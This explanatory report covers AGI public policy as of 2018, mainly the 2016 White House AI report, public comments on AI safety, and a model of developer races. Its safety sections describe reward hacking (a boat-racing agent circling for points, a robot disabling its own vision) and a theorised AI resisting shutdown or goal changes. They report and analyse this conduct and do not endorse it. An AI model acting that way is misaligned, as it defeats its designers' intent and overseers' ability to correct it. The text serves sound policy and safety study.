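# Public policy on artificial general intelligence as of 2018: the United States and other governments

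## What did artificial general intelligence mean in 2018, and why did it worry some researchers?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. No such system existed in 2018. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone would ever build one, and a small group of them had begun to study how people could keep one under control. Governments were writing AI strategies that dealt with research money, jobs, privacy and weapons, but few had said anything about AGI. The United States had said more than most. In October 2016, the White House published a report that defined AGI and took a position on the fears about it.

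The AI of the time was narrow AI, built for one kind of task. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) gives game playing, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. Progress had been quick. On a popular image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. But many such systems would also label random noise as a specific object with high confidence, and machine translation had only just become usable. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered several board games with one method. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), from the Australian National University,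 describes AlphaZero as part of a trend towards generality but ranks every existing system below people.

### Two definitions of AGI

The National Science and Technology Council used "General AI" to mean a notional future system whose behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". OpenAI, an AI developer that had made AGI its mission, instead defined AGI in its April 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) blurred the two definitions by quoting the Charter's wording and then saying that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

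The OpenAI and White House definitions would classify some systems differently. A hypothetical system might keep accounts, write software, draft contracts and run warehouses better than people do, but be unable to follow the plot of a novel. If those jobs and others like them made up most paid work, the system would be AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under the White House's, which requires ability across "the full range" of mental tasks. A system that matched an ordinary person at every mental task but beat nobody at anything would meet the White House definition but not OpenAI's, which requires the machine to do better than people. OpenAI's definition also requires autonomy, which the White House's does not, so it would exclude a system that needed a human instruction at every step, however clever its answers were. Paid work also includes jobs such as nursing and plumbing, which a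 purely cognitive test leaves out.

Neither text specifies whether machines are being compared with an average person or an expert. Still, the choice of definition matters to a government that wants to know when AGI has arrived. Under the White House definition, machines could take over most paid work and officials could still correctly report that there was no AGI.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

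Superintelligence is a level above AGI. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but they do not qualify either because they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect.

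An intelligence explosion is one supposed route from AGI to superintelligence. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Bostrom thought going from roughly human level to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

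Many doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. The National Science and Technology Council called it far from certain, and thought it equally plausible that machine intelligence would keep rising gradually even after passing the human level. Everitt and colleagues discuss several objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. One is that speed is not the same as intelligence, because a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Another is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. They respond with Bostrom's point that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day. They find Walsh's objections far from conclusive, but also find little consensus about what would happen after AGI. The explosion matters to the safety argument mainly because it would leave people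 little time to fix mistakes, which have more ordinary causes.

### How a badly written goal becomes a danger

To train a machine learning system, a designer has to write an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes. Training then adjusts the system until the score is high. In reinforcement learning, the branch that most concerned safety researchers, the score is a reward that the system (the "agent") collects by acting in an environment. The designer's wishes enter only through the formula, and many are hard to express that way. For example, a person who asks for a clean office also wants the furniture left undamaged, but wouldn't think to say so.

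*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned this difficulty into a research programme. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They described five problems using the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
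|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and leaves out everything else | It knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds a high score that defeats the purpose | Rewarded for an office free of messes, it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | It should throw away candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but can seldom ask the owners |
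| Safe exploration | Trying things out in order to learn does damage | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The place of use differs from the place of training | It brings harsh factory-floor cleaners into an office |

The obvious fixes tend to fail. A designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that might break. If the designer instead subtracts points for any change to the surroundings, the robot will also try to stop other people from changing them. A subtler version compares the robot's effects with what would have happened had it done nothing, but doing nothing is not a safe baseline when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Rewarding a proxy can also fail. Cleaning an office well may take a lot of bleach, but if the reward depends on how much bleach is used, the robot can earn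 just as much reward by pouring it down the drain.

A capable system makes this problem worse because it searches harder for high scores, and it can often find them where the written objective differs from what the designer meant. This had already happened. Everitt and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent, trained by OpenAI researchers in 2016, that went round in circles crashing into obstacles instead of finishing the race, because doing so earned more reward. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce a circuit that keeps time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

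*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested the question more systematically in a set of small artificial environments. With some tuning, its two learning algorithms became good at earning the reward they could see, but they failed the tests of whether they did what the designers wanted. The paper calls this failure expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for handling the problem. The result shows that ordinary training did not solve the problem, but it provides little evidence about how hard a solution would be to find.

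Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, a claim he called the "orthogonality thesis". If so, intelligence alone would not ensure that an AGI did what people meant. It might understand that its designers had made a mistake and have no reason to care.

People could then try to switch it off or rewrite its goal. In the most disputed step of the argument, Bostrom reasons that a rational system will avoid having its top goal changed from X to Y, because the change would make X less likely. His example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which resists any attempt to change that goal. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with nearly every goal, so a system could pursue both without its designer asking for either. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it.

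In 2018 the evidence for this step was mostly theoretical. According to Everitt and colleagues, the formal version of Bostrom's argument holds only for an agent that judges future plans by its present goals, can predict how changes to itself would affect its behaviour, and has goals that do not themselves favour such changes. Common learning algorithms of the time failed to meet at least one of these conditions, but that does not make them safe, because such an agent may tamper with its own reward instead. One of the partial remedies was to leave the agent unsure of its goal, so that it treats a human's attempt to shut it down as evidence that being off is better. This design depends on assumptions about how rational the human is, and the agent may ignore the command if the human seems likely to choose badly.

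Failures at each of these steps can do more harm as systems become more capable. A speech recogniser's errors annoy its users, but a system that runs an industrial process can do harm before anyone can intervene, and Amodei and colleagues saw a general trend towards this kind of autonomy. Everitt and colleagues extend the argument to AGI. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so when two agents with conflicting goals share a world, the more intelligent one will typically get its way.

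Not everyone who worked on the early steps accepted the later ones. Amodei and colleagues avoided stories about superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and argued that accidents in modern systems were reason enough to do the research. Everitt and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether an AGI had to be an agent with goals at all. A large collection of specialised tools that increasingly automated AI research might become superhuman without any part of it making long-term plans. The usual reply is that an AI that acts by itself is more useful than one that waits for instructions, so somebody will build it, particularly if several organisations are competing.

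### Races between developers

Competition was a separate worry, which a technical solution to safety would not remove. If safe AGI takes a year longer to build than unsafe AGI, a developer who spends the year may lose to one who does not, and each knows that the other faces the same choice. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. The trigger would typically be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, a commitment that a rival could fairly read as a decision to race.

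Everitt and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which sharing information between teams makes a dangerous race more likely, so openness is not an easy fix. One company's promise could not solve a problem like this, and researchers had begun to bring proposals to governments.

### Who makes technology policy in the United States

No single federal body was in charge of AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, and its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. In May 2016 the NSTC set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI with members from about twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Social Security Administration. The Congressional Research Service's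 *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), a briefing by Congress's research staff, reports that some experts think the NSTC has too little authority over the agencies.

The National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) fund much of the country's public AI research, while regulators such as the Department of Transportation decide what a self-driving car may do on the road. Outside experts advise the government but cannot give orders. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reports to the White House, and JASON, an independent group of scientists, advises mainly on defence. Congress writes the laws and controls the budget.

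Official documents about AI differ considerably in force. A report gives findings and recommendations, which an agency may ignore. A strategy sets priorities for agencies, but has little effect unless they act on it and Congress funds it. A bill is only a proposal. According to the U.S. Senate's *Laws and Acts*, it goes to the president once both chambers have passed it in identical form, and becomes law with the president's signature. The president may veto it instead, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes that Congress rarely reaches the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Glossary of Statutory, Legislative and Regulatory Terms* explains that a concurrent resolution, even when passed by both chambers, never goes to the president and lacks the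 force of law.

### Whether there was any policy on AGI

Everitt and colleagues reviewed what governments had done by May 2018 and concluded, "It could be said that public policy on AGI does not exist." They meant that it was seldom separate from AI policy as a whole. AI policy typically consisted of financial incentives, such as grants and tax concessions, and a first look at ethical, legal and social issues, with detailed proposals to come later.

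As a summary of a dozen governments in one sentence this is hard to improve on, but it runs together several things that a government can do separately. It might define AGI and then ignore it, or pay for useful safety research without ever using the term. Five questions make the verdict easier to check:

- Did the government define AGI in an official document?
- Did it watch for AGI, by giving someone the job of looking for signs that it was coming?
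- Did it fund research on making AGI safe, including work on present-day systems that would carry over?
- Did it regulate AGI, with a rule that developers had to obey?
- Did it coordinate with other governments, or with developers, about AGI in particular?

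## What did researchers ask governments to do about AGI?

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public how the United States should prepare for the future of AI. The request listed eleven topics, including law, jobs, training data and the safety and control of AI systems, but did not mention AGI. The office would not consider answers longer than 2,000 words. Felten and Lyons (2016), who worked at the office, reported 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry.

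The 161 responses to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) vary a great deal. Radiologists wrote about patient data, a truck driver wrote about losing work to automation, and one person wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Several respondents appear more than once. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to make AGI safe, later published *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, which quotes passages on AI safety and long-term outcomes from fourteen of the responses.

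### Requests for safety research

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at the University of Oxford, thought that human-level AI might arrive within decades and that accidents with very advanced systems could pose serious risks to society. It asked the government to fund research on four topics. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, were among the five problems that Amodei and colleagues had published that summer. The other two were interruptibility, meaning algorithms with no incentive to resist being switched off, and value learning, which means inferring what people want without asking them, even when they behave irrationally.

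The institute also suggested that the NSTC's AI subcommittee work with groups already watching for long-term risks. It called regulation based on such concerns "extremely premature and undesirable" because current systems were far too weak to threaten society on that scale.

MIRI sent two responses. In the main one, its director Nate Soares explained that researchers were worried about badly written goals, which a system might pursue all too well, rather than about machines becoming conscious and rebelling, as in films. In the passages that MIRI quotes, Soares asks for work that combines machine learning with program verification (proving that software behaves as specified) and the mathematical study of agents. He also recommends against broad regulation.

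Andrew Critch, also at MIRI, wanted machine learning researchers to learn from computer security. Machine learning researchers often build something and see what happens, while security experts spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. Critch also advised against alarming the public to win support, because experts who suddenly face public criticism can become defensive and commit themselves to a hasty view, such as that the problem is too distant to think about.

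OpenAI devoted one paragraph of its response to value alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. It argued that public money could help researchers start early instead of reacting to serious problems later. Most of the response dealt with nearer-term problems, such as road signs subtly altered to fool a self-driving car. OpenAI also expected AI to make most people permanently unemployable, and warned that countries ahead of the United States in AI would be able to "out-smart us". This argument for staying ahead is in tension with the fear of races that OpenAI expressed in its Charter two years later.

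The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed that at least 5 percent of AI funding go towards safety, robustness, value alignment and making systems easier to interpret. It did not explain how it arrived at that figure.

The aircraft maker Boeing used the bluntest language about AGI, writing that it "has dubious benefits and ominous consequences". After a drone went out of control over Washington in 2010, Boeing began looking into a separate device that would monitor a drone's flight controls and step in if the drone did anything unexpected. It thought the same design could later control more general AI. It also argued that nobody can prove that a learning system will never do something wrong, so regulators should license such systems after statistical tests, much as they license drivers. The monitoring device depends on engineers being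 able to describe normal behaviour in advance, which they can do for a drone but would find much harder for a system that can take on any task.

### Objections from the sceptics

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with over 3,000 members, told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It said recent successes at narrow tasks, such as AlphaGo's, had created the false impression that machines already had general intelligence.

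AAAI cited no survey for its claim about researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute cited one in which most respondents expected AI to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person before 2050. Both claims can be true, since a machine could do most jobs that well without far exceeding people at nearly everything. According to Everitt and colleagues, some of the survey's respondents had attended conferences about AGI. Those respondents may have been more inclined than other researchers to expect AGI.

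The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), another professional society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come. In the passage MIRI quotes, the group worried about exaggeration in both directions. People who overrate AI may use it carelessly where it does not work, and their disappointment can lead to a backlash against research.

Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo argued that the word "autonomy" misleads people. In computing, it means that a program uses its own results or outside data to decide its next step, but the public takes it to mean free will. They pointed out that a robot vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable path but will never climb the walls, because it has neither the instructions nor the parts to do so. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop wills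 of their own, but it does less to address the worry about badly written goals, because the boat-racing agent that went round in circles also stayed within the limits of its program.

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, made a similar mistake about its opponents. It said that fears of rogue AI assumed machines could become sentient, but Soares had denied making that assumption.

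The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted officials to stop discussing doomsday scenarios and to regulate only if "the prospect of harm becomes realistic enough". Whether this is good advice depends on how much warning there would be. If AI improves gradually and causes small accidents before large ones, governments lose little by waiting. In an intelligence explosion, the evidence may come too late for governments to act on it. The center did not object to safety research, though, and quoted the Future of Life Institute's support for it with approval.

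| Respondent | Long-term danger | Research | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Serious risks, perhaps decades away | Four safety topics | None on these grounds for now |
| MIRI | Systems may pursue the wrong goals | Foundations of safety and control | No broad regulation |
| OpenAI | Alignment will matter in the very long term | Public funding, starting early | None proposed for AGI |
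| Boeing | AGI has "ominous consequences" | Ways to test for harm | Licences for AI systems |
| AAAI | Most researchers doubt superintelligence | A new discipline of AI safety engineering | Field by field, with no blanket laws |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fears misunderstand AI | Safety and bias | Existing law covers AI well |
| Niskanen Center | Speculative | Support for safety research | None until harm is realistic |

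The respondents disagreed most about whether superintelligence deserved official attention. They largely agreed that somebody should do safety research and that governments should not pass sweeping laws. But they wanted different research, and a government could fund AAAI's programme generously without funding Critch's. AAAI thought that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so safety research could borrow from existing safety engineering. Critch thought that trial and error would not work for a superintelligent machine, and that people needed a theory for reasoning about it before they switched it on.

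A few academics asked for rules. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan imagined a social media company in 2032 whose AI's only goal is to maximise profit. The system calculates that one party's presidential candidate would be better for business, and changes what users in swing states see. Toyama proposed licences and government oversight for the riskiest systems, with stiff penalties for unauthorised use. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of all advanced AI. He also asked for research on detecting hidden systems by their use of energy, computer chips and network bandwidth.

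### A model of the race to build AI

Critch, Soares and the Future of Life Institute all warned about races between developers. Soares and the Future of Life Institute suggested collaboration across countries and companies, while Critch admitted to being unsure how to bring it about. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already worked out a mathematical model of such a race, which they published in a journal in 2016. It works as follows:

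- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
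- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

A large µ means ability matters more than cutting corners. In the model, the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

Take two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and a µ of 2. Suppose that their capabilities happen to be 1.5 and 1.2.

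If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. A team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by about 0.005. But it would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, lowering its expected payoff by 0.005. These effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to lower its safety. In general, the teams choose *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

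If each team knows only its own capability, a weaker team has more reason to take risks, because it will probably lose if it plays safe. In equilibrium, each team chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In this example, that is half the team's capability, so the stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent risk of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team can see how far behind it is. It regards losing as no better than disaster, so it will drop nearly all its precautions if that would let it win. The stronger team can only be sure of winning if it scores at least 1.2, the most its rival can reach. It therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, the gap between them, and the risk of disaster rises to 70 percent. In general, the stronger team's safety level is the gap divided by *e*, up to 1.

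The next table gives the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two such teams might have.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams that know they are close together, or know they are weak, have more to gain from taking risks. However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. Having no information about capabilities is never more dangerous than either.

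Enmity and the number of teams also affect the risk. With a µ of 2, halving the enmity reduces the risk from 33 to 19 percent when teams know only their own capabilities, and from 42 to 23 percent when they know everyone's. With full enmity and no information, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour building trust and merging projects. OpenAI's later promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI would have a similar effect.

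The model's result applies only to information about how capable each team is, so it is not a general warning against openness. The paper recommends sharing technologies and discoveries to reduce enmity, and acknowledges that secrecy can get in the way of trust. By this reasoning, a government might do harm by publishing a ranking of AI developers but might do good by paying for joint safety research.

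Nobody had data to estimate µ or *e* for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model has no regulator, and each team in it knows exactly how much danger it creates. Real developers disagreed about whether there was any danger, and a team that believed there was none might skip precautions even without a rival.

### How many projects were there?

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 AGI projects. Most were in companies or universities, few had known military connections, and nearly all were in the United States or countries allied with it. This suggests that AGI work was mainly civilian in 2017, and that a government hoping to influence it would have to deal with companies and universities.

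Baum relied only on published information, so 45 is a minimum, and the count would not include a secret military project. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) later documented many projects that the first survey had missed. Not all 45 projects were serious contenders in a race, since a project could qualify by working towards AGI without being close to it.

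### Rules from outside or norms from within

Projects spread over many countries are hard for any one government to regulate. In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international agency that would develop a common framework for regulating AI. A global body could stop developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules. But it would need the consent of the countries that led in AI, and Everitt and colleagues saw growing talk of an AI "arms race" between them. It would also have to find projects that their developers tried to hide. Erdélyi and Goldsmith focused on present-day problems, such as autonomous weapons and political advertising, so their agency would have needed further powers to deal with AGI.

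In another 2017 paper, which Everitt and colleagues summarise, Baum doubts that outside pressure alone would work well, because rules can backfire by leading researchers to look for ways around them. Measures that make researchers want to build safe AI are more likely to succeed, either alone or together with rules. Baum suggests conferences and groups that make safety a normal part of the job, and help from customers who already want safe products, such as car manufacturers and the military. Baum also suggests asking researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, because people dislike acting against what they have said. The paper recommends against describing AGI as a race, because a race implies that someone wins, and there might be no winner if AGI is built hastily.

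Relying on norms suits a small field whose members know one another. Norms have less influence on a company whose managers overrule its researchers, or on a developer outside the community. In the race model, one team that drops its precautions can force careful rivals to drop theirs. Norms might therefore fail when competition is most intense and they are most needed.

The Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 norms for AI development, in January 2017 after a conference in Asilomar, California. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, systems that can improve themselves should be strictly controlled, and superintelligence should benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. Many AI researchers signed the principles, which made it harder to dismiss these concerns as the worries of outsiders. The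 California legislature endorsed them in 2018. But the principles contain no penalties and no way to test whether developers comply.

Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn wanted any policy on superintelligence to reduce the risk of accidents and destructive competition, spread the benefits widely, and take account of digital minds that might deserve moral concern. They also thought that governments might need to act quickly. These aims can help people judge a proposal, but a legislator could not turn them into a bill. They can also conflict, because consulting everyone whom superintelligence would affect could keep governments from acting quickly.

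In February 2018, Miles Brundage and colleagues from 14 organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to consider, before publishing, how others might misuse their work. Everitt and colleagues describe the report's scenarios as covering both AI and AGI, but it looks only about five years ahead. Its advice is therefore relevant to AGI mainly through the habits it would encourage.

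The best-known call for regulation came from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and a co-founder of OpenAI. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI threatened the existence of human civilisation and that governments should regulate it before something went wrong. This was a much stronger demand than OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute or MIRI had made a year earlier, and the kind of public alarm that Critch had advised against. But Musk proposed a modest first step, which was for governments to learn as much as they could about the state of AI before writing any rules. The Future of Humanity Institute had already asked the White House to do something similar.

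## What did the White House conclude about AGI in 2016?

The White House spent five months of 2016 collecting views on AI before it published its own. In May, Ed Felten, a computer scientist serving as deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of public workshops and a new working group of officials. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, linked the announcement to recent public talk of an apocalyptic threat from machines that learn. Felten wrote more calmly that AI "carries some risk", like any transformative technology, and raises policy problems ranging from jobs to safety.

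### How officials prepared the report

The working group was the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Felten led it with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), was its executive secretary. The council said the subcommittee's job was to coordinate agencies, give technical and policy advice, and follow the progress of AI in industry, research and government. The Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the White House's own National Security Council all had seats on it.

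Fortune (2016) reported in May that there would be four workshops. OSTP ended up holding five, and more than 2,000 people attended in person.

| Date in 2016 | City | Subject | OSTP's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
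| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The Pittsburgh workshop was the one most relevant to AGI, although its organisers had nearer-term problems in mind. Spice (2016) promised 17 technical experts in the press release *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) gave the example of a self-driving car going through roadworks on a rainy night. Safety becomes harder to ensure if the car keeps changing its behaviour through learning, and harder still if it must deal with other systems that are also learning. CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, which the organisers posted on a website for researchers, gave a commercial reason to attend: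 many practitioners thought that the adoption of AI would depend more on safety and control than on better algorithms.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers from government agencies, universities and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Uber on the public day, but none from the groups that studied the dangers of AGI. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke the day before at a smaller technical workshop. Felten, the official in charge of the report, was on the programme for both days, so he had a chance to hear them.

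The subcommittee wrote the report, and its parent body, the council's Committee on Technology, reviewed it and agreed with it. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the covering letter on 12 October 2016. The White House published the report that day, along with a companion plan for federal research. The next day it held the Frontiers Conference, which Felten and Lyons had announced in September.

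### The passage on AGI

The report spends about a page on AGI. The National Science and Technology Council agreed with the industry experts it had consulted that AGI was at least decades away. A "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems, with little success. A footnote explains that narrow AI is a collection of separate problems, each of which seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could turn one solution into general intelligence. In another footnote, the council warned readers not to assume that a machine that does one task well has much broader abilities.

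This was a fair description of most AI in 2016, but it is weaker as evidence about the future, because it assumes that later systems would also need a new method for each task. Two pages later, the council gives a reason to doubt that assumption when it describes machine learning as a general approach to finding solutions to many different problems, given data about them. If one approach can learn many tasks, the chasm may be narrower than it looks. AlphaZero was later a small step toward such an approach.

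The council then described what it called a dystopian vision of the intelligence explosion, in which people can no longer understand or control the resulting machines. If the machines also controlled many critical systems, people could end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council noted that science fiction had long featured this scenario and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it.

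The White House report did not mention the researchers who had written to OSTP that summer with the same concern, or their explanation that the danger lay in badly written goals. Without that explanation, a reader could easily assume that the concern depends on machines turning against people.

The council contrasted this with a more positive view, which it said many researchers held. In that view, intelligent systems work as helpers, assistants, trainers and teammates, and their designers have made them safe and ethical. The two views are not really rival predictions, because the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI also wanted AI that helped people. But they doubted that anyone yet knew how to design a very capable system that would do so, and the positive view assumes that somebody will work this out.

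The council concluded that "long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI should have little impact on current ...". It argued that near-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare was to address existing risks, such as those to security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they bring. It added that people working on AI in government and business should consider its long-term social and ethical effects as the field advanced.

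The passage ends more cautiously, stating that prudence called for "some attention to the possibility that harmful super-intelligence might someday become possible", but that this concern should not be the main driver of AI policy. That is a weaker claim than the verdict a few lines earlier. A concern can be far from the main driver of policy and still justify a research programme or a full-time official.

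The conclusion also covers only superintelligence. The council did not discuss what would happen if machines reached human-level intelligence but did not surpass it. Such machines could still do most mental work, and whoever owned them might gain a lot of power.

### Safety and control

The report returns to safety 24 pages later, in a section that never mentions general AI. Experts at the workshops had said that worries about safety and control were among the main barriers to using AI in the real world. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable, but did not propose that anyone enforce this standard.

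The main difficulty is moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" outside, where it will meet objects and situations its designers did not anticipate. The report's chapter on regulation shows why this is hard for self-driving cars. A car that obeys every traffic law is not safe enough, because a skilled driver will sometimes cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash. Such cases are rare, but driving in the United States results in only about one death per 100 million miles, so a car must handle a great many rare cases correctly to match that record. A learning system is most reliable when its training data include a similar case, and the data are most likely to lack rare cases.

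Testing helps, but high average accuracy can hide serious failures. The council described a photo-captioning system that did well on most pictures but labelled some close-up photos of dark-skinned people as gorillas. The system had no concept of race or of the history that made this error so offensive. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended listing possible bad outcomes and writing specialised tests for each. Like subtracting points for breaking a vase, this works only for problems somebody has thought of, so it would have caught the captioning error only if that error had been on the list.

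The report comes closest to the argument about badly written goals in its discussion of fairness. The council called it a common misconception that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose. It used an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a system trained to spot false names might learn that a first name nobody else has is probably invented. This rule could work well across the whole population and still wrongly flag people from a small ethnic group whose names are unusual in the data. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the data represented the population accurately. The council said that fairness and safety were related at a technical level, but did not discuss what the same kind of failure would mean in a much more capable system.

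The council quoted all five safety problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, along with the paper's example of a cleaning robot. It summarized them as the question of how to give intelligent machines common sense. The robot might be superhuman at detecting dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet. The council added that researchers were making slow progress.

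A lack of common sense explains the mop example but not reward hacking. A robot that disables its own vision to avoid seeing messes may understand what it is doing. The summary therefore makes the problem sound like one that greater intelligence would fix. But Amodei and colleagues had described some failures that greater intelligence could make worse, and those are the part of their paper that matters most for AGI.

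The council's remedy was for AI to become a mature branch of engineering. It described three stages that such fields typically go through:

- In the craft stage, talented amateurs rely on intuition.
- In the commercial stage, skilled practitioners follow accepted rules of thumb and manufacture products for sale.
- In the mature stage, educated professionals use rigorous methods and well-established theory.

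AI in 2016 was still as much art as science. The council thought AI practitioners could learn from the engineers who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. Those engineers know how to check that a system works as intended, manage risk, and make a safety case, a documented argument that something is safe enough to use.

This is good advice for robots and cars, and it closely follows what AAAI had requested. It may not be enough for AGI, partly because engineering fields mature as engineers learn from failures that people can survive and study. Critch had argued that trial and error would not work for a superintelligent machine. Maturing also takes time, and the council could be patient because it believed that AGI was decades away.

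### The recommendations

The report ends with 23 recommendations. Three of them, on monitoring progress, address AGI most directly, and another four relate to it less directly.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The federal government | Give priority to basic and long-term AI research |
| 19 | AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies | Work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering |
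| 20 | The US government | Write a strategy for international engagement on AI, with a list of topics |
| 21 | The US government | Exchange information and collaborate on research with other governments, industry and academia |

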